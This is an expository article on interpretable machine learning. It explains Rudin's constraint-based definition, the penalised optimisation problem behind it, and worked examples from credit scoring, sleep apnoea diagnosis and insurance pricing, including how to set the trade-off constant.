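# Interpretability as a domain-specific constraint on machine learning: Rudin's definition, the optimisation problem behind it, and the case against explaining black boxes

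## What Rudin's definition says and the terms it relies on

Interpretable machine learning is machine learning with models that people can understand. A machine learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, doctors to estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, and courts in the United States to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on an index card and work out by hand, while others contain millions of numbers, and nobody can trace how they turn a loan application into a refusal.

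Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier to understand. People who know the domain choose the constraints, and a computer then searches for an accurate model that meets them. Most of this method is the same as ordinary model fitting.

### Fitting a model to past cases

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans. Each record lists five features of the applicant (income, total debt, years of credit history, missed payments in the last two years, and years in the current job) and whether the applicant later defaulted. The bank wants a function that takes a new applicant's five features and predicts whether they will default. Learning such a function from cases with known outcomes is called supervised learning.

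The bank needs a loss to compare candidate functions. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is on one example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the 1,000 loans is called the empirical risk, and with the 0–1 loss it equals the share of loans the model gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Modellers often use a smoother loss instead, such as the logistic loss, because a computer can minimise it more easily.

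What the bank really cares about is the true risk, the error rate it should expect on future applicants. A flexible enough function can memorise the 1,000 loans and still do badly on the next one. How far the two risks can drift apart depends on how many functions the bank had to choose from. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, give a bound for a choice among K functions with N training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

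true risk ≤ empirical risk + √( (log K − log δ) / 2N ).

Suppose the model multiplies each of the five features by a whole number between −100 and 100, adds up the results and predicts from the sign of the total. K is at most 201⁵, and with 95% confidence the true error rate is no more than about 12 percentage points above the training error rate. If the bank allows only the multipliers −1, 0 and 1, this margin shrinks to about 6.5 points. These are worst-case figures and real gaps are usually smaller, but a smaller set of models makes the training error a better guide to the true error.

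The common remedy for memorising is regularisation. The modeller adds a penalty to the average loss, for instance one that grows with the number or size of the coefficients, and minimises the sum. Ustun and colleagues note that standard methods do this mainly to improve accuracy. Rudin uses the same kind of penalty for whatever makes a model hard to understand.

Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the bank has three candidates and charges an amount C for each feature a model uses.

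| Model | Loans misclassified | Average loss | Loss plus penalty, C = 0.01 | Loss plus penalty, C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | 100 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| Two features | 112 | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.114 |
| One feature | 150 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.151 |

At C = 0.01 the two-feature model is optimal, even though it gets twelve more loans wrong than the five-feature model. At C = 0.001 the five-feature model is optimal. The two models tie at C = 0.004, where the penalty for three more features equals the 1.2 percentage point difference in error.

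The bank could also set hard constraints. If its loan officers insist on at most three features, that rules out the five-feature model at any value of C. They might also require monotonicity, which here means that an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. The bank would then reject any model that violates this requirement, however accurate.

### Two wordings of the definition

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form", either to make it useful to someone or to make it obey structural knowledge of the domain, such as monotonicity, causality or the laws of physics. She expanded this workshop paper into a journal article in 2019 and kept the phrase.

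The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) makes the definition its Principle 1. In this version, an interpretable model "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints" meant to make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. These constraints can differ dramatically between domains.

The later wording drops "usually" and makes human understanding the purpose of every constraint, whereas under the earlier wording a model could qualify solely because it respected a physical law. A model can now also qualify because it makes its predictions or the data clearer, even if parts of its own calculation stay obscure. The form of the model has become one constraint among others, and the survey treats the choice of a tree or a particular neural architecture as an example of an interpretability constraint.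 Neither wording sets a threshold, since "more easily" is a comparison and the definition doesn't specify how easy is easy enough.

Rudin intends the definition mainly for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising.

### The general optimisation problem

The survey turns the definition into a problem that a computer can at least attempt:

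min over f ∈ F of (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

Here zᵢ is one training example, in the bank's case the five features of one past loan and its outcome, and n is the number of examples. F is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees or all linear models, and f is one model in F. The first term is the average loss. The interpretability penalty is a number that rises as f becomes harder to understand, and the trade-off constant C is the increase in average loss the modeller will accept to lower the penalty by one unit. The interpretability constraint is a condition that f must meet even if that reduces accuracy. If C is zero and there is no constraint, the problem is empirical risk minimisation over F.

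*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Rudin, Barnett and colleagues based on the survey, summarises the soft version as "be sparse if it doesn't sacrifice accuracy" and the hard version as "be sparse". A sparse model is one with few parts. The wording of the soft version is a little too strict, because a penalty with a positive C sacrifices some accuracy whenever the gain in sparsity outweighs the loss. In the bank's table, accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

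Rudin and colleagues say that the solution to the optimisation problem may still not be interpretable enough for practice, and that a user might prefer a slightly worse solution that is more useful. The modeller may also start with the wrong idea of what interpretability means in the domain and have to revise it with experts, sometimes several times. The same formulation also applies to problems without known outcomes, such as grouping similar customers, if the modeller uses a loss suited to the task.

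The general form goes back to work on scoring systems, which are linear models with a few small whole-number points that a person can add up. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, a paper they revised in April 2014, first write it as a maximisation: accuracy plus C times an interpretability score, subject to interpretability constraints. They then turn it round into a loss plus a penalty. In October of that year Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, gave the compact version:

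min over λ of Loss(λ; D) + C · Φ(λ), subject to λ ∈ L.

D is the training data and λ is the list of coefficients in a linear classifier. Φ is the interpretability penalty, which covers qualities the modeller wants but would give up for enough accuracy. L is the interpretability set, the coefficients the modeller will accept. For the bank, L might hold only whole numbers from −10 to 10, with the coefficient on missed payments never below zero. The 2021 problem has the same structure but replaces λ with a general function f, so it also covers trees, rule lists and neural networks. In her 2018 paper and its expansion, Rudin instead uses λ for the trade-off constant and minimises the fraction of misclassified examples plus λ times the size of the model.

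### An older demand

People wanted models they could understand long before this formula. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in the 1980s Donald Michie judged machine learning on two separate scales, predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the machine had learned. Accuracy was easier to measure, and definitions from the 1990s kept only that scale.

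Yves Kodratoff, a French researcher, objected at the time. His manifesto went out by e-mail on 13 May 1994, according to KDnuggets' *1994 KDD Nuggets Index* (1994), and he lectured on it in Vienna that July. In *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, Kodratoff (1994) reported that industrial applications of machine learning had almost nothing in common. The algorithms they needed ranged from simple to very complex, and some had noisy data while others could tolerate no noise. The one thing all the users wanted was results they could comprehend. "The problem is that we do not understand comprehensibility!" he added, and proposed making it a research topic in its own right.

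In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Interpretable Models*, Rüping (2006) came close to the later formula. After reviewing attempts to define interpretability, he settled pragmatically on letting the user name either a class of models to stay within or a measure of complexity to minimise. These correspond to the hard constraint and the soft penalty, though Rüping offered them as alternatives and Ustun and Rudin put both into one problem. He also distinguished understanding a statement from believing it, since "Rhinoceroses can fly" is easy to understand but nobody accepts it. Ustun and Rudin borrow this example to argue for constraining the signs of coefficients, so that a model does not contradict what domain experts already know.

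### Why there is no universal definition

Rudin cites Kodratoff, Rüping and Alex Freitas's 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models for the claim that interpretability depends on the domain. From this she concludes that an all-purpose definition is impossible. The clearest example is sparsity, which helps with a table of loan data because a model that uses three features is easier to follow than one that uses fifty. For photographs, the same rule would favour a classifier that uses only a handful of pixels, which wouldn't help anyone understand its predictions. People also differ over what is interpretable within one kind of data. Rüping reports that experts with prior knowledge called short decision trees "unnatural", although the trees were more accurate than the experts.

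Rudin defends this position mainly by comparing interpretability with predictive performance, for which nobody expects a single best measure. A search engine needs the relevant pages near the top of the list, whereas a screening test must not miss the few people who are ill. Researchers have developed many measures, including accuracy, precision, recall and the area under the ROC curve, and they choose what fits the problem without concluding that the word "performance" is meaningless. Rudin and her colleagues think interpretability deserves the same treatment, and regard any attempt at a complete list of interpretability measures as futile. They argue that if a chosen measure helps with the problem at hand, the modeller is better off including it.

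The comparison justifies having many measures, but it gives less reason to think that any one of them measures understanding. A bank can compute a model's error rate from predictions and outcomes alone. It can also count the model's features mechanically, but the count matters only as a stand-in for what a loan officer can follow, and only loan officers can show whether it is a good stand-in. Critics find the definition vague on this point.

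Later writers have mostly kept Rudin's constrained form but questioned what the constraint should contain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, finds no universal consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but broad agreement that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) credits Rudin with the idea of minimising loss subject to the model being interpretable, adds that it must be interpretable for a particular target, and treats how to formalise that condition as an open question. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025), industry experts write down their requirements, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets all of them. This gives a clear yes or no, but it turns every preference into a hard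 constraint.

### Black boxes, degrees of transparency and explanations

An interpretable model is usually contrasted with a black box, which for Rudin is a model that is either too complicated for any person to follow or kept secret by its owner. Outsiders know which variables a complicated public model uses and what form it has, and they can try to analyse its parts, but they may not even be able to feed test cases to a simple secret model. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Owners who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it bigger, because competitors could easily reconstruct a very sparse model from its outputs.

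The optimisation problem deals only with complexity. A penalty on the number of features can produce a model small enough to print on a card, but the owner must still choose to publish it.

Rudin places models on a spectrum of complexity. At one end are fully transparent models, where a person can see how all the variables jointly produce the prediction. At the other are models under light constraints, such as one whose output must rise as a certain variable rises, or one that favours the variables experts consider important when all else is equal. A neural network for the bank that always counts an extra missed payment against the applicant would belong near the lightly constrained end. This domain-specific constraint makes one fact about the network easier to grasp, but nobody can follow most of its calculation. The network is therefore somewhat interpretable and still a black box in the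 sense of being too complicated. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partially interpretable models for this reason, and they prefer fully interpretable ones for most problems with tabular data.

Complicated models are often left as they are and explained afterwards. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, often a second, simpler model, that summarises what the black box does. If the bank's neural network refuses an applicant, such a method might identify debt as the factor that weighed most heavily. One calculation then produces the refusal and another produces the explanation, and whether the two agree is disputed. A scoring system uses only one calculation, and the points that the loan officer adds up are the reason for the refusal.

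A short explanation can come from either source. Rudin describes a loan model that refuses any applicant who meets at least one of a long list of conditions. Nobody would want to read hundreds of conditions, but the bank can show an applicant the one she met, such as a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts, and that condition is enough for the model to refuse her.

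*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject differently from Rudin, as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The definition covers both constraining a model and analysing it after training, which the paper calls model-based and post-hoc interpretability. A method applied to a black box can therefore qualify if people learn something relevant from it. It can't make the black box interpretable under Rudin's definition, which applies to the model itself, because a later explanation leaves the model unchanged. Murdoch and colleagues also expect that constraining a model can reduce its accuracy when the data are complex, which Rudin disputes.

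## Turning a domain's requirements into penalties and constraints

The penalty and the constraint in Rudin's equation are placeholders that the modeller must define for each domain. The modeller first has to decide whether the problem needs an interpretable model at all. Besides low-stakes uses such as advertising, Rudin and colleagues exempt two kinds of decision. The first is decisions that a person can check or correct afterwards. For example, when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, a doctor can see whether the outline is right and redraw it if not. The second is decisions where the explanation would be trivial and the model is completely reliable, such as a finding that a mammogram shows no lesion.

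That second exception is narrower than it looks. A correct finding of no lesion needs no explanation, but every screening model is sometimes wrong, and a hospital would want to trace the cause of a missed tumour. Rudin and colleagues make a similar argument about self-driving cars. Even a very reliable car could crash because its vision system failed, and investigators would then need to know why.

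### Readers and requirements

If the problem does need an interpretable model, the modeller has to find out who will read it and how they will use it. Ustun and Rudin point out that a model can be clear to one audience and meaningless to another, because people differ in their expertise, their knowledge of the data and the notation they are used to. A doctor at a bedside may want a score they can get by adding points, while an actuary who has to defend a price may prefer a curve for each rating factor.

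The people who will read the model have to help write its requirements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that defining interpretability for a domain and constructing the features both take domain expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. Experts don't usually state their requirements as formulas. A doctor might say that high blood pressure can't make a patient safer, and the modeller has to turn this into a condition on a coefficient.

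### The class of models is already a constraint

Choosing the model class F is itself a constraint. Searching only among scoring systems gives the same result as searching among all functions and rejecting everything that isn't a scoring system. As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues suggest decision trees and rule lists for fairly clean tabular data, especially categories that interact in complicated ways. Scoring systems suit medicine and criminal justice, where people may want to memorise the model, and additive models suit continuous measurements, such as those in large sets of medical records. For images, sound and text, they suggest neural networks whose internal parts each represent a separate concept, or models that base predictions on similar past cases.

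The type of data also determines whether it makes sense to count features. Sparsity helps with tables because each column has its own meaning, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. An explanation of an image model has to be visual because individual pixels have no such meaning. It could, for instance, compare part of the new picture with part of a familiar one.

### The main requirements as formulas

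Linear classifiers, which have one coefficient λⱼ for each feature xⱼ, are the easiest case. Ustun and Rudin give each coefficient an indicator αⱼ, which is 1 if the model uses the feature and 0 if it doesn't. With P features available, a limit of ten is

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_P ≤ 10.

A limit like this suits any model that people must calculate by hand. The same indicators can also control which features appear together. The condition α(male) + α(female) ≤ 1 prevents a model from including both features, and α(heart attack) + α(hypertension) ≤ 2α(stroke) allows heart attack or hypertension only in a model that also uses stroke.

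Whole-number coefficients, which suit medical scores, require a constraint such as λⱼ ∈ {−10, …, 10}. The modeller can also penalise awkward numbers more heavily. In one of Ustun and Rudin's examples, a coefficient between 1 and 10 in size must add at least 1% to training accuracy, and one between 11 and 100 at least 5%. If coefficients can only be 0 or 1, the model becomes a checklist that predicts "yes" when enough of its conditions hold. These restrictions make the best model harder to find because the solver can no longer adjust coefficients smoothly.

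Monotonicity means that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ differs from x only by a higher value of feature j. In a linear model, the coefficient λⱼ must be at least 0. The constraint is useful because correlated features can give a coefficient the wrong sign. If heavier patients also tend to have high blood pressure, a fitted model may give too many points for weight and then subtract some for high blood pressure. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2014) cites 2001 work by Pazzani and colleagues, which found that medical experts were more willing to use models with monotonicity constraints and that the constraints often did not reduce accuracy.

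Additivity requires the model to have the form

f(x) = β + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s_P(x_P),

where β is a constant and each s is a function of one feature. A reader can plot each function and see the whole of that feature's contribution. Many additive models also allow functions of two features, which a reader can view as heat maps. Functions of three features would be difficult to draw, so modellers usually stop at pairs.

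Wang and Rudin's own constraint comes from the way doctors set priorities. A falling rule list is a series of if-then rules in which each person gets the risk attached to the first rule that fits, and the risks must fall from top to bottom:

p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ … ≥ p_L.

Their list for breast tumours starts with irregularly shaped tumours in patients aged 60 or over, which have an 85% risk of being malignant. Tumours with spiky margins in patients aged 45 or over come next at 78%, and tumours that fit none of the six rules have a risk of 10%. A doctor looking only for the most urgent patients can stop after the first few rules.

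In *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, Chen and Rudin (2017) write the whole task as an instance of the general equation. They minimise the weighted classification error plus C times the number of rules, while requiring the rules to follow the falling order and draw their conditions from a fixed menu. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the first rule picks out clients who bought in the previous campaign and have no credit in default, 65% of whom took up the new offer. Among clients who matched none of the rules, 7% did. Chance variation in small samples can make a strictly falling list impossible, so they also provide a "softly falling" version.

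### Features that experts prefer

Experts often know which features matter without knowing how much. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to give features different penalties. If the penalty for feature k is 0.02 higher than for feature j, Ustun and Rudin's model will use k in place of j only when this raises training accuracy by at least two percentage points.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed a penalty for data with many correlated features. The lasso, a standard penalty equal to the sum of the absolute coefficients, may keep a feature that merely accompanies the outcome and drop an established risk factor that is correlated with it. Let u be the sum of the absolute coefficients on features the experts did not name, and k the square root of the sum of squared coefficients on those they did. The penalty, which Wang and colleagues call EYE for "expert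 yielded estimates", is

EYE = u + √(u² + k²).

Suppose two features are interchangeable and the experts named only one of them. A coefficient of 1 on the named feature adds a penalty of 1, while the same coefficient on the other adds 2, so the model uses the named one. If the experts named both, a coefficient of one half on each adds a total penalty of only about 0.71, so the model keeps both. Named features are still penalized, so the model can drop them if they don't improve its predictions.

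Wang and colleagues tried the penalty on two hospital problems. In the first, they predicted *Clostridium difficile* infection in 143,602 hospital stays from 4,739 features, 264 of which specialists had identified as known risk factors. In the second, they predicted death among 4,000 intensive-care patients from 130 features, 16 of them taken from an established clinical score. The AUC in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. Agreement measures how highly the known risk factors, or the features from the clinical score, rank by coefficient size, with a maximum of 1.

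| Model | Infection: AUC | Infection: agreement | Death: AUC | Death: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| EYE with a shuffled expert list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

EYE agreed with the experts far more than the lasso did, and its AUC was lower by less than 0.01. A model using only the experts' features did much worse, especially for infections.

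For the last row, Wang and colleagues simulated mistaken experts by shuffling the list at random. In the infection data, the model mostly did not follow the shuffled list and predicted almost as well as before. In the intensive care data, the model's agreement with the list stayed high. They suspect that the features in that data are so strongly correlated that the data support a random list as well as the real one. With such data, a model's agreement with experts is weak evidence that the experts are right.

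### False alarms and physical laws

Some requirements concern the model's errors. If N⁻ is the number of training cases without the condition, Ustun and Rudin limit false positives to 20% with

(number of those N⁻ cases that the model labels "yes") / N⁻ ≤ 0.20.

A similar formula can cap the share of all people the model labels "yes", for example at 25% when a service can help only a quarter of them. Neither limit makes a model easier to understand. Ustun and Rudin include them because their idea of interpretability covers how likely people in a domain are to use the model. Rudin's later definition is narrower. These limits can enter the equation in the same way as the others, whether or not they count as interpretability constraints.

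Rudin and colleagues also list the laws of physics among the possible constraints, and they count building such laws into models as one of ten major challenges for the field. Newton's law of cooling gives a simple illustration. Suppose f(t) is the predicted temperature of a machine part at time t, in a room at temperature A. According to the law, the part cools at a rate proportional to how much hotter it is than the room, so f′(t) = −k(f(t) − A) for some constant k. The modeller can check this at m points in time and penalise the average squared departure:

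penalty(f) = (1/m) Σᵢ [f′(tᵢ) + k(f(tᵢ) − A)]².

The modeller can instead restrict F to functions that satisfy the law exactly, which have the form A + B·e^(−kt), and fit only B and k. Anyone who knows the law can understand the resulting model. With the first method, f could be a large neural network that satisfies the law but is otherwise impossible to follow.

### A scoring system for sleep apnoea

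Ustun and Rudin combined several of these formulas in a tool for diagnosing sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. They worked with physicians at the Massachusetts General Hospital Sleep Laboratory, who supplied records of 1,922 patients, each described by 112 yes-or-no features about their health and sleep. About 77% of the patients had the condition.

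The physicians wanted the model to catch as many cases as possible while raising false alarms for at most 20% of patients without apnoea. They wanted no more than ten features, so that other physicians could understand the model quickly. The model also had to respect well-known risk factors, so hypertension, for example, could not lower a patient's score.

Ustun and Rudin wrote the 20% limit as a hard constraint and then weighted the loss so that one missed case cost as much as a false alarm for every healthy patient. The solver therefore had every reason to use up its allowance of false alarms if doing so caught more cases. They capped the number of features at ten and kept a penalty on the count, but made it so small that the model would never give up accuracy to save a feature. Sign constraints took care of the known risk factors. The coefficients had to be whole numbers between −20 and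 20. After three hours of computing, the solver produced this score:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 18 |
| Body mass index 25 or over | 10 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 10 more |
| Snoring | 8 |
| Hypertension | 6 |
| Bronchitis | 4 |
| Cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness) | 2 |
| Dozes off while watching television | 2 |
| Retired | 2 |
| Female | −8 |

The model predicts apnoea if the total is above 19. A 45-year-old man who snores and has a body mass index of 30 scores 18, but if he also has hypertension he scores 24. The physicians liked being able to check hypothetical patients like him without a calculator. All the points are even, so they could halve every number and use a threshold of 9 without changing any prediction.

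To estimate how the method would do on new patients, Ustun and Rudin fitted the model ten times, each time leaving out a tenth of the patients for testing. The false alarm rate stayed within 20% on the training data every time. On the patients left out, the models detected 61.7% of apnoea cases on average, but raised false alarms for 25.1% of those without apnoea, and for 34.8% in the worst test. A hard constraint applies only to the training data, so a clinic that cannot accept more than 20% would have to set a stricter limit in training and check the false alarm rate on other patients.

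Of the eight standard methods they tried for comparison, only the lasso could meet all three demands, and it did so in about 13% of the 39,000 settings they tested. It caught 47.5% of cases with a false alarm rate of 11.7%, so part of the scoring system's lead in cases caught came from predicting apnoea more often. Ridge regression, another linear method, used 110 features and beat the scoring system on both measures, catching 68.7% of cases with 21.1% false alarms. The physicians' other requirements therefore made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

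### An insurer's version of the equation

Patrick Laub, Tu Pho and Bernard Wong adapt Rudin's equation to their own industry in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. They replace the single trade-off constant with a separate weight ω for each requirement:

min over f ∈ F of average loss + ω₁P₁(f) + ω₂P₂(f) + …

Each P is a penalty, and hard requirements go into the definition of F. Six requirements come from the classical pricing models that actuaries already accept and from the research literature. The model must show exactly how each feature affects the price and how features interact, and rank the features by importance. It must also be sparse, smooth and, where actuaries expect it, monotonic.

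An additive model meets the first two requirements. Laub and colleagues train a small neural network for each feature and each chosen pair of features, and rank the networks by how much their outputs vary across customers. The plots show everything the networks contribute, so nobody has to understand the networks' weights.

For monotonic features they use a function defined by a row of values v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, joined by straight lines, with the condition vₐ₊₁ − vₐ ≥ 0. After each training step, the algorithm moves any values that break the condition to the nearest ones that satisfy it. Smoothness is a soft penalty. It samples a curve s at evenly spaced points a distance h apart and adds up

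|s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| / h²,

which is zero along a straight line and large where the curve bends sharply. Sparsity does not appear in their objective at all. They first select the most important features and then the most useful pairs, and they leave the number of each to the modeller's judgement.

They tested the model on 163,212 Belgian motor policies by predicting how many claims each policyholder would make. The final model used seven features and five pairs of features. Its fitted curve met the requirement that expected claims rise with the bonus-malus level, a rating that gets worse as a driver makes claims. The model predicted slightly better than every alternative, including an unconstrained neural network. Its negative log-likelihood, a measure of error, was 0.3788, compared with 0.3795 for the network.

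Laub and colleagues judged interpretability by checking the model against their list and looking at the plots themselves, without testing other readers. The age of the car appears in one curve and three heat maps, so an actuary who wants its full effect on a price has to add up four functions. On artificial data whose true curves were known, the smoothness penalty sometimes flattened real turning points, which made the plots easier to read but less accurate.

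### Penalties that make a network easier to explain

Other researchers have used the same kind of equation to make a black box easier to explain. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained neural networks so that a small decision tree could closely imitate their predictions. In outline, they solve

min over f of average loss + C · (size of the tree that imitates f).

Wu and colleagues report that, on medical tasks involving sepsis and HIV, people could simulate the resulting models more easily than networks trained with ordinary penalties on coefficients, with no loss of predictive power. A single tree sometimes approximates the whole network poorly. For such cases, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) divides the inputs into regions that make sense to people and encourages the network to resemble a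 small tree in each.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) describes a similar method in which the penalty measures the quality of post-hoc explanations. One version rewards fidelity, the match between an explanation and the network's output. Another rewards stability, so that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Training with these penalties improved fidelity by at least 25% and slightly improved accuracy. The paper places the method between models that are interpretable by design and explanations added afterwards.

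These penalties fit the equation, and Rudin's definition allows for models whose predictions alone become easier to understand. But the fidelity penalty needs no domain knowledge, which is odd given that the definition is built on domain-specific constraints. In each case the network still makes the decision, and people read an approximation of the network. If the small tree predicts as well as the network, the hospital could use the tree instead. If the network predicts better, its advantage must come from patients on whom the two disagree, and the tree's explanation of the network is wrong for those patients.

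## Choosing between a penalty and a hard limit, and setting C

Once the requirements are written as formulas, the modeller has to decide which to enforce as hard limits and which to add to the loss as penalties. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) suggests a limit when a model that breaks the requirement would be unacceptable, and a penalty when people would accept a model that meets the requirement less well if it were accurate enough. The sleep physicians would not accept more than ten features, so their score needed a limit. A bank that prefers short models but doesn't require them can use a penalty, but then it has to choose C.

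### What C means when the loss is the error rate

C is easiest to choose when the loss is the share of training examples the model gets wrong and the penalty is the number of terms. At C = 0.01, as Rudin explains, the modeller would give up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one term shorter. The best model therefore keeps a term only if removing it would raise the training error by at least one point, or ten more mistakes on 1,000 loans.

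The modeller can also set a higher penalty for some features than for others. When M of the N records lack a feature and the modeller fills the gaps with estimates, Ustun and Rudin add M/N to C for that feature. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have no recorded length of credit history. The penalty for that feature would rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and the model would use it only if doing so prevented at least 60 mistakes.

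Ustun and Rudin also work out which values of C are worth trying. With N examples and P features, the solver finds the most accurate model if C is below 1/(NP) and the sparsest if C is above 1 − 1/N. (A caption in their paper reverses the two.) For 1,000 loans and 20 features, the bounds are 0.00005 and 0.999. Below 0.00005, the total penalty for using all 20 features is less than the 0.001 that one misclassified loan adds to the objective, so shortening the model never justifies an extra mistake. Above 0.999, a single term adds more to the objective than 999 misclassified loans.

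The upper bound is much higher than it needs to be. The penalty doesn't apply to the model's constant, so a model with no features can predict the more common outcome for everyone without being penalised. If 200 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, this model has an error of 0.2, and at any C above 0.2 every other model is worse. The same reasoning limits the model's size, because k terms add kC to the objective. The best model therefore has at most 0.2/C terms, or 20 at C = 0.01. Ustun and Rudin prove a more general version, in which the best model has at most 1/C terms.

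Within the useful range, most changes to C have no effect. For any one model, the objective is its error plus C times its size, which is a straight line when plotted against C. The solver returns the model whose line is lowest at the chosen C, so the answer changes only where two lines cross. *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (2016) proves that the set of best solutions changes in steps. For sparse regression, *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) shows that a solution that is best at two values of C is also best at every value between them. In the bank's earlier table, the two-feature model is best at both 0.005 and 0.01, so trying 0.007 is unnecessary. Ustun and Rudin ran more than 200 values of C on breast cancer data with nine features, although by their own count these could produce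 at most nine different results.

### What changes with logistic loss

Scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no are usually fitted by minimising the logistic loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) describes C in this case as the amount of log-likelihood the modeller would give up to remove a feature. The paper restricts C to values between 0 and the loss of a model whose coefficients are all zero, which is log 2, or about 0.69.

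Few loan officers could say how much log-likelihood to give up for a shorter form, and the modeller can't convert C into a number of mistakes. Suppose a new term raises the predicted probability of the correct outcome from 60% to 90% for 25 of the bank's 1,000 loans. The loss on each of those 25 falls from 0.51 to 0.11, so the average loss over all the loans falls by slightly more than 0.01. At C = 0.01 the term would stay in the model, although it changes no classifications. Another term might correct several loans that were narrowly misclassified and still be left out, because it lowers the average loss by less than 0.01.

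### Cross-validation or a stated trade

Rudin and colleagues say the modeller can set C by cross-validation or according to the trade-off the user wants. Ustun and Rudin cross-validated the sleep apnoea score by fitting the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the patients each time. To set C, the modeller repeats this procedure for each candidate value and chooses the one with the lowest average error. This method works with any loss and doesn't require anyone to state a preference.

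Cross-validation is good at removing terms that make predictions worse on new cases, but the error on the left-out data doesn't account for what a shorter model is worth to the people who use it. If the error rates in the bank's table held up on new loans, cross-validation would favour the five-feature model because its error rate is 1.2 points lower, even if the loan officers would accept twelve more mistakes per 1,000 loans in return for a two-feature model.

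The bank could instead ask its loan officers how many extra mistakes per 1,000 loans they would accept to remove one line from the score. If they say five, C is 0.005. But their answer may depend on how long the score already is. Going from four lines to three might let them memorise it, while going from 14 to 13 would hardly help. A single C can't reflect this difference, because it adds the same penalty for every line.

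It may be easier to show experts the options. For risk scores, Ustun and Rudin suggest capping the number of features at one, then two, and so on, with C set to a tiny value such as 0.00000001. Each run returns the best model within its cap, and the modeller can cross-validate all of them. Rudin and colleagues have found it useful to build many models that meet the known constraints and let experts choose, because the reasons experts give for their choices help refine the definition of interpretability. There is less guidance for decision trees. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reports that researchers had no standard way to tune the size limit or penalty of optimal trees and had not compared the methods in use.

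### When a penalty and a limit give the same model

In some problems, a penalty and a hard limit can give the same result. Suppose a model consists of a single number x and its loss is (x − 3)². If x can be no more than 1, the loss is lowest at x = 1. If the modeller instead adds a penalty of C·x to the loss, the minimum is at x = 3 − C/2, so C = 4 also gives x = 1. Every other limit between 0 and 3 has a matching C.

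This works because the problem is convex. The loss curves upwards like a bowl, the penalty is a straight line, and any value between two permitted values is also permitted. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems the solution under a limit also minimises the penalised objective if C equals the limit's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier exists under mild conditions and is the rate at which the best loss would fall if the modeller relaxed the limit slightly. In the example it is 4. Modellers rarely know it in advance, so even in a convex problem they may have to try several values of C.

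Because the lasso penalty is convex, a modeller who uses it with a convex loss can get the same models by capping the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lasso is also much easier to minimise than a count of terms, but Rudin and colleagues warn that it is strongly biased when the model has to be very sparse. Removing most of the features requires a large C, which also shrinks the coefficients that remain.

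A model with two coefficients, a and b, shows how this happens. Suppose the loss is (a − 5)² + (b − 2)², so the best values are 5 and 2, and the modeller wants to keep only one term. The lasso reduces both coefficients by C/2 until they reach zero. It removes b only when C reaches 4, and by then a has fallen from 5 to 3 and the loss is 8. A penalty on the number of terms would also remove b once C passed 4, but it would leave a at 5, with a loss of 4.

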